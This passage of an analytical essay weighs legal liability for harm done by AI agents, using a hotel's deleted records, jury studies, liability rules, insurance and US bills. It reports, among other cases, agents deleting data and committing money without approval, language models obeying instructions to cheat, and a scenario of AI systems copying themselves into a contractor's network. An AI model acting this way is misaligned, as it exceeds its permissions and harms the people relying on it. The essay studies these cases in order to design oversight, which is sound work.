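If people hold users less responsible when they set only an objective, some users may prefer to keep their instructions vague. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without explicitly telling it to. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report them.

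| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The last figure is less dramatic than it looks, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest and people who turned it at random would have scored 14%. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported rolls instead. A second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

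Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier on the conscience, because people never have to tell the machine to lie. They also asked participants about their feelings, but the answers had no clear interpretation. Still, someone who turns a dial to "profit" behaves much like an owner who says "cut the bill, and I don't want to know how". If jurors reason like the participants in the bank studies, that owner would also fare better in court than one who had named the records to delete.

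The interface seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked AI systems for no more of it than they asked people. In a second task, about declaring taxable income, they asked AI systems for only slightly more cheating than they asked people.

Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they would earn more by obeying, while four language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the comparison shows that delegating to AI can remove a safeguard. A clerk may refuse a bad order, so an owner who replaces the clerk with an AI agent has to find another check.

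### From vignettes to verdicts

Researchers can change one fact in a vignette and keep the rest the same, but nobody can do this with a real trial, and the results are hard to apply to one. Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient towards the makers of semi-automated cars when both driver and car had failed, and suggested national safety rules instead. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, McGee. But it also ordered Tesla to pay heavy damages, and Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) presents the verdict as a warning that blaming the driver may not work with juries. One case cannot settle whether the prediction is right, because McGee's driving may have been worse than Tesla's design.

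A jury's ranking of the parties by fault is probably more reliable than the percentages it assigns. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had meant to contribute to it, had an obligation to prevent it and had been able to prevent it. When the answers made one party look worse than another, participants gave the worse party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When the answers were the same for two parties, their shares of fault were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Another jury might therefore have agreed that McGee was more at fault than Tesla but given Tesla 20% or 45% of the fault instead of 33%. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would then have been about $26 million or $58 million.

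Vignettes also present as given some facts that would be disputed in court. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that, according to experts, proper tests could have anticipated the AI's failure. In the hotel's case, the two sides would dispute whether the skipped tests would have made a difference. The developer's rating of 81.8 shows how people might judge it once the hotel has established that they would have.

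Nguyen and colleagues' participants also differ from jurors. All had a university degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey quit before the end. Those who stayed had to pass a test on the legal concepts, which they could retake as often as they liked. Real jurors hear the law from a judge, often after days of conflicting evidence, and nobody tests whether they understood it.

Jurors must also reach a verdict together, whereas the participants in these experiments worked alone. Discussion could correct individual mistakes, such as the promise that one participant invented. It could also magnify a slight bias because, as Franklin and colleagues point out, people tend to adopt the majority's view. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. The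 hotel's case would have businesses on both sides, so neither attitude would clearly favour one of them.

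## How liability is divided and what it does to oversight

A jury's percentages do not settle how much money the hotel receives, because one of the parties may be unable to pay. The rules for dividing a loss matter most when the party most at fault is a small firm, as in the hotel's case. They also affect oversight, since a company that expects to pay for a loss has a reason to watch its agents.

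### Dividing the $100,000

Suppose a jury finds the booking firm 50% at fault, the developer 30% and the cloud provider 20%. The agent gets no share, although some mock jurors wanted to give it one. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the hotel can collect the whole $100,000 from any one of them. A company that pays more than its share can then seek the excess from the others through a claim called contribution.

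If the jury thinks the hotel should have kept its own copy of the records, it might put 10% of the fault on the hotel. The other shares then shrink to 45%, 27% and 18%. The table gives the results with and without the booking firm's bankruptcy, assuming a bankrupt firm has no insurance and pays nothing. The developer's payments are shown after any contribution.

| Situation | Several: hotel recovers | Several: developer pays | Joint and several: hotel recovers | Joint and several: developer pays |
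|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | $100,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Booking firm is bankrupt | $50,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Hotel 10% at fault, everyone can pay | $90,000 | $27,000 | $90,000 | $27,000 |
| Hotel 10% at fault, booking firm is bankrupt | $45,000 | $27,000 | $90,000 | $54,000 |

The two rules differ only when someone cannot pay. Under several liability the hotel bears the unpaid share, while under joint and several liability the developer and the provider bear it. Joint and several liability seems fairer where the hotel did nothing wrong, since both companies were careless and helped to cause the loss. But a provider with 5% of the fault could have to pay for the whole loss if the other two companies could not pay.

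The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, an American model law from the 1970s, offers a compromise when the victim is partly at fault. It divides the bankrupt firm's $45,000 share among the developer, the provider and the hotel in proportion to their fault. The hotel bears $8,182 of it and recovers $81,818.

English courts generally apply joint and several liability to parties that cause the same damage. American states differ, and Florida mostly uses several liability, which is why Tesla owed only its third of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model law for American states that would apply joint and several liability to the companies along the AI supply chain. Tsalidis works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI. In a separate summary, the institute complains that developers use contracts to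 push liability onto smaller companies (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

Joint and several liability limits that tactic, because a contract between the developer and the booking firm does not bind the hotel. The developer could still make the firm promise to reimburse it, but the promise is worthless if the firm is bankrupt. The developer therefore has a reason to care who its customers are. It might, for example, refuse to let a firm switch off approvals unless the firm has insurance.

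Colorado adopted a rule in 2026 that divides responsibility between an AI system's developer and its deployer according to their relative fault. The rule is part of the state's law on automated decisions about people, such as hiring, so it would not cover a deleted database. Suppose a recruitment tool unlawfully rejects an applicant. If the developer tested the tool poorly and the employer ignored clear warnings, a court might assign 30% of the responsibility to the developer and 70% to the employer.

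Relative fault determines each company's share of the damages, but not who bears the loss when one of them can't pay. Colorado has generally used several liability since 1986, which means each defendant owes only its own share, so an applicant whose employer had gone out of business would probably recover only the developer's $30,000. Dividing liability by fault gives both companies a reason to take care, but it also gives the developer a reason to write long warnings, which can lower its share even if no employer reads them.

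### Employees, tools and hospitals

Under English law, an employer can be liable for wrongs its employees commit, which is called vicarious liability. Vicarious liability does not extend to AI systems, because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a legal wrong.

An organisation can still be vicariously liable for an employee's negligence in using an AI tool (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026, *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*). If a clerk at the booking firm had carelessly switched off approvals, the firm would have to pay for the clerk's mistake, though not for the agent's.

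This gives a firm the reason Schneier described for replacing people with AI, even when the agents are no safer. Suppose a well-supervised clerk and a well-supervised agent each have a 1% chance per year of deleting $100,000 of records, the clerk through carelessness. The clerk's mistakes cost the firm an average of $1,000 a year. The firm owes nothing in negligence for the agent's mistakes, because nobody at the firm was careless, though its contract with the hotel may still make it pay.

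A non-delegable duty narrows the gap because an organisation that owes one stays liable if the person it gives the work to does it carelessly. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the council could be liable for the contractor's negligence because the school had taken her into its care and had given the contractor part of its own job. Mandagere lists other examples, including an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients.

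Mills & Reeve notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added this subject only in the final version of its statement. In the taskforce's example of the NHS trust with a defective diagnostic tool, the trust can claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. If the trust pays the patient £100,000 but its contract caps the developer's liability at £20,000, the trust must bear at least £80,000 itself.

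The example is open to challenge, because a hospital might argue that it had bought equipment and had not delegated anything. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a splinter from a faulty metal tool flew into a worker's eye, and the House of Lords cleared his employer, which had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that rule in 1969, but only for employees. The Taskforce's view is more convincing when the AI tool makes the diagnosis, which is the hospital's own job, than when a doctor consults it.

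A non-delegable duty also differs from strict liability because, under *Woodland*, the outside party must have been negligent. A patient would therefore probably lose if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. The hotel could not rely on such a duty, because a business that buys booking software is not in its supplier's care as a pupil or patient is.

### Strict product liability in the European Union

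Under the European Union's Directive 2024/2853, claimants must prove a defect instead of carelessness. The directive covers software, whether installed or used over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A 1985 directive still covers products that reached the market before 9 December 2026.

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which for an AI agent is the developer that sells it. A company that supplied a defective component, such as the underlying model, is also liable. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as if it had made it. If two of these companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

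A deployer is not on this list unless it also made, imported or modified the system. If the agent deletes a private customer's family photographs, the customer can sue the developer under the Directive but needs another legal ground to sue the owner of the booking firm. The owner's carelessness does not reduce what the developer must pay the customer, although the developer may be able to recover some of that money from the owner later. The customer's own carelessness can reduce the payment.

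Under strict liability, the customer must still establish a defect, with help from the Directive's presumptions. In most member states, the developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would rarely help a developer that had skipped ordinary tests.

### When a missing check is negligent

American courts often decide whether someone was careless by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand turned this comparison into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a failure to keep watch. A barge whose attendant had been away for 21 hours broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible for the sinking because an attendant on board could have called nearby tugs to pump out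 the water.

In Hand's formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* should be the amount by which the precaution lowers it. Suppose the booking firm could pay someone $2,000 a year to check its agent's planned deletions, and this would cut the yearly risk of the hotel's loss from 5% to 1%:

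(5% − 1%) × $100,000 = $4,000

The check costs $2,000 and saves $4,000, so leaving it out is negligent. If it cut the risk only to 4%, it would save $1,000, and a reasonable firm could leave it out.

On these figures, skipping the $2,000 check would also count as a factual cause of the loss. The check would have prevented four in every five losses, so the probability of causation is 80%. A firm that skips the check therefore has to pay for every loss, an average of $5,000 a year. A firm that pays for the check is not negligent and owes nothing for the losses that still occur.

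Under strict liability, the firm would pay for the remaining losses too. The table compares the firm's average yearly costs under both rules and includes cases where it pays for only half the loss or has only $20,000 to lose.

| Liability rule | Cost without the check | Cost with the check | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, firm pays the whole loss | $5,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, firm pays the whole loss | $5,000 | $3,000 | Yes |
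| Strict liability, firm pays half the loss | $2,500 | $2,500 | It makes no difference |
| Negligence, firm has only $20,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | No |
| Strict liability, firm has only $20,000 | $1,000 | $2,200 | No |

The last two rows show the main weakness of relying on lawsuits to encourage oversight. A small firm can run an agent that does far more damage than the firm could pay for, so it saves money by skipping a worthwhile check. Strict liability does not solve this, because the firm still cannot pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance might, and so might joint and several liability if it led developers to insist on the check.

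### Risks that no check removes

Strict liability has a different advantage, which the economist Steven Shavell set out in 1980. It discourages people from doing something dangerous as well as from doing it carelessly. Suppose letting an agent reorganise live data is worth $5,000 a year to the firm but carries an 8% risk of the $100,000 loss, however closely anyone watches. The expected loss is $8,000, so the firm should not use the agent this way.

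A negligence claim might not stop the firm from using the agent. The hotel could argue that using it for this job was careless in itself, but courts usually ask which precaution the defendant left out, and here there was none to take. Under strict liability, the firm would expect to pay $8,000 for a benefit of $5,000, so it would give the work to a person instead. Strict liability can also discourage uses that are worthwhile overall. If the agent's work also saved the firm's customers $4,000 a year, the total benefit would be $9,000, but the firm would still stop using the agent unless it could charge customers for those savings.

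Strict liability also removes most of the worry that monitoring creates evidence against the firm. In the earlier example of 100 deletions, a monitor and the staff behind it prevented 56, and 24 of the remaining 44 had an alert on record. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all 100 losses without the monitor and for 44 with it. Even if courts doubled the damages for the 24 deletions where staff had failed to act on an alert, the firm would pay the equivalent of 68 losses.

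These benefits depend on who is strictly liable. The Directive gives the developer a reason to build an agent that asks before deleting anything, and perhaps to make approvals hard to switch off, but it gives the owner no new reason to stay on a Friday evening to monitor the agent. That reason has to come from negligence law or the firm's contracts.

### Sorting cases by the agent's log

Some legal scholars want to keep fault but give courts a better way of assigning it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts classify the harmful step by asking four questions that a log can answer:

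1. Did a human set an objective?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that objective to the harmful one?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for example by doing something irreversible, without asking for confirmation?

If a person controlled every step, the system counts as a tool and ordinary product law applies. If a person followed the system's advice, as when lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions invented by ChatGPT, liability depends on whether the system's output was clearly marked as uncertain and whether the person checked it. If the system chose how to achieve a person's objective, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility shifts towards whoever built or configured the agent without proper limits.

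Yao takes one example from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The sponsorship was a means to his objective, but he had never approved it. Yao would ask whether the agent should have had a spending limit or a duty to confirm.

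Finally, the system may have replaced the user's objective with one of its own. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons the job for a private errand, which lawyers call a frolic. In that case, the user is not liable for the system's acts, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

In the hotel's case, the answer to all four questions is yes. The owner set an objective, deletion was a means to it, the key allowed it, and the agent never asked. Yao's method would therefore assign much of the liability to the developer, but the owner would still bear some. A user who knowingly puts an agent into an autonomous mode may bear a larger share of the fault.

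The comparison with contractors is seriously weakened by the fact that nobody can sue the agent. People who hire contractors can usually avoid liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor instead. The comparison also gives owners a reason to keep instructions vague, since an owner who specifies less has less control over how the agent does the work. Köbis and colleagues found that vague instructions already make cheating easier. Courts could avoid these problems by treating the decision to switch off approvals as careless in itself, whether the agent resembled a contractor or an employee acting outside the job.

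The logs are also a problem because the developer or deployer most likely to be sued usually controls them. Yao accepts this and would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design and shift the burden of proof. That goes further than *Keefe*, which leaves the burden on the claimant. Even when the log is complete, a court should rely on the commands and approvals it records, not on the agent's stated reasons.

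Yao would also require developers to include certain features, such as confirmation before high-risk actions and logs that reveal any tampering. A judge can more easily establish whether an agent had a confirmation step than whether its choice was reasonable. It is harder to judge whether the step worked, and Yao concedes that users may get used to clicking through it. No one has yet compared the method's results with court decisions.

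### Companies that AI systems run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that holding humans liable will not be enough, because people will not watch every agent closely. In its opening story, a homeowner lets an AI system speed up the internet connection. The system makes 17 copies of itself and enlists other companies' models, and together they connect to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives, nobody can tell which system made the decision, and some of the systems no longer exist.

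One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own but AI systems run. The law would treat the company as a person that can hold property, sign contracts and appear in court, without having to treat any AI system as one. Each official action would need a digital certificate identifying the company, so a victim could trace the action to the company's human owners. The owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

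Arbel and colleagues also expect liability to influence the AI systems directly. An AI system needs computing power and money to pursue almost any objective, and paying damages would reduce what its company has. The systems in charge would therefore avoid harmful acts and share control only with systems they trusted. Companies that failed to do this would run out of money, and better organised ones would remain. The argument requires AI systems to respond to incentives, but not to be conscious.

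It fits the hotel's case poorly. The agent had one task for one evening, and a loss to its company months later might have no effect on its choices. If the A-corp held only $30,000, the hotel would have to seek the other $70,000 from the owners and prove what they should have done.

The certificate is also better suited to contracts than to accidents. A bank can refuse to deal with an AI system that has no certificate, but an agent that finds a working key can delete a database without showing a certificate, as the PocketOS agent did. To prevent this, cloud providers would have to demand a certificate for every dangerous command. Arbel and colleagues recognise that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss making the scheme compulsory.

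They also respond to the fear that such companies would gradually take power away from people. This objection is hard to dismiss, because the scheme works only if AI systems have assets they want to keep, and those assets would give them influence.

A House bill would take a much smaller step by requiring the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for identifying agents and whoever is behind them. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though federal contractors would face some pressure to meet them. The standards would help victims find a defendant without giving AI systems any property.

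### Insurance and no-fault funds

Insurance can compensate victims when the firm that owes them money cannot pay. If the law required the booking firm to insure its agent for $100,000, the hotel could recover from the insurer even after the firm went bankrupt. A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries on a no-fault basis since 1974, in exchange for barring most lawsuits over them. A similar fund for AI could collect a levy from developers or deployers and pay the hotel within weeks.

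Yao mainly objects that insurance determines who pays but not who was responsible, and that it can make companies less careful. Whether it does depends on whether the premium reflects each firm's risk. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a firm with a 5% yearly risk should pay $5,000 and one with a 1% risk should pay $1,000. If the insurer can tell the two firms apart, the $2,000 check lowers the premium by $4,000, and the riskier firm will buy it. If every firm pays a flat $3,000, that firm saves $2,000 by skipping the check.

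Yao suggests using interaction logs to set insurance premiums, which would be more practical than using them to sort every accident into a legal category. An insurer can verify from a log whether approvals were turned on, but it cannot easily tell whether anyone read the requests. The insurer would need the log before any accident, when the firm has less reason to tamper with it.

Accidents with AI agents are also more likely than house fires to happen together. If 1,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year, the insurer expects ten losses, or $1 million. If all of them run the same model and a faulty update raises the risk to 20%, the insurer expects about 200 losses, or $20 million. Insurers could limit how many customers with the same model they cover, or the government could agree to cover the largest losses. But government cover would give the developer less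 reason to test its updates unless the developer paid for it.

Of the three proposals, insurance would help the hotel most, because it pays without waiting for courts to settle the agent's legal category or its company's assets. A no-fault fund would pay even more reliably, but its investigators would have less reason to find out what went wrong. The fund could correct this by charging developers more when their agents cause more losses and publishing the reasons.

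### The US government's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has presented liability as an alternative to new safety rules. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). He opposed any liability exemption for AI companies and thinks the government should not act as their "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, also argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

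These officials assume that existing law already makes someone liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that some legal experts doubt this, partly because few precedents settle how careful developers must be or how to divide responsibility between them and their users. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

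Weil's warning applies best to crimes. In civil cases, negligence and contract law already apply to many of the people behind an agent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough to handle new situations. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) adds that he still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

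Lawsuits are also a poor response to harm that costs nobody much money. When Anthropic disclosed that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, no victim had a large claim. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded on 9 October by telling companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Eastland notes that the task force did not say what would happen to companies that failed to do so. A rule with a reporting deadline and a fine would have been clearer.

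The AI researcher Gary Marcus supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that liability is pointless without suitable regulation. This goes too far, because the hotel could sue the booking firm under ordinary contract law. But he is right that the two serve different purposes. A regulator can require a firm to carry out a check before anyone is hurt, even if the firm has only $20,000 to lose.

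### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several standards of liability, none of which was law in autumn 2026. The strictest is in Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which she released as a discussion draft on 7 October. Stanciuc explains that it would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the Act would make it easier for third parties, such as the hotel, to sue developers. It would do less to make owners supervise their agents, unless developers passed on the cost or restricted what owners could switch off.

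Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the federal hacking law and impose criminal and civil liability. A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes separate tests for operators and developers. Operators would be liable for knowingly reckless use of an agent that causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

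That test for developers would fit the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability and could hardly deny knowing they had it. A claimant would not have to prove that OpenAI knew of the attack itself. The bill would probably not help the hotel, since an agent that uses a valid key from the account's owner to delete records has not hacked anything.

The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025, would apply US product liability law to AI systems nationwide. According to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the federal government, states and private claimants could sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, among other grounds. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) describes the Act as a minimum standard that states could exceed, and as part of a worldwide trend towards treating software as a product.

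Two other drafts rely on a duty of care, which is closer to negligence. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. That draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including California's ban on the autonomy defence, depending on the final wording.

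Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in 2025 with a bill to protect developers from some lawsuits when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their tools. PYMNTS reports that developers would first have to publish a description of the model and its main design specifications. The bill would make professionals more responsible for checking, which makes sense only if the published information reveals the tool's weaknesses.

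Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing of advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto them, but his administration supports liability, so that part is easier for him to accept than compulsory testing.
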